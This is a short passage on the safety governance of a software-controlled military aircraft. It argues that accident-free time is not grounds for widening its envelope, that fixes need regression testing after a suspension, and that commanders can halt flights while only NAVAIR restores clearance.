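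A period without accidents should not be enough to widen the envelope, because the aircraft may not have met the difficult cases. After a suspension, engineers should show that the corrected software handles the original event and that the correction has not caused failures in other situations. The aircraft could then return with tighter limits. Any commander who uses the aircraft should be able to stop its flights at once, but only NAVAIR should be able to restore the clearance.
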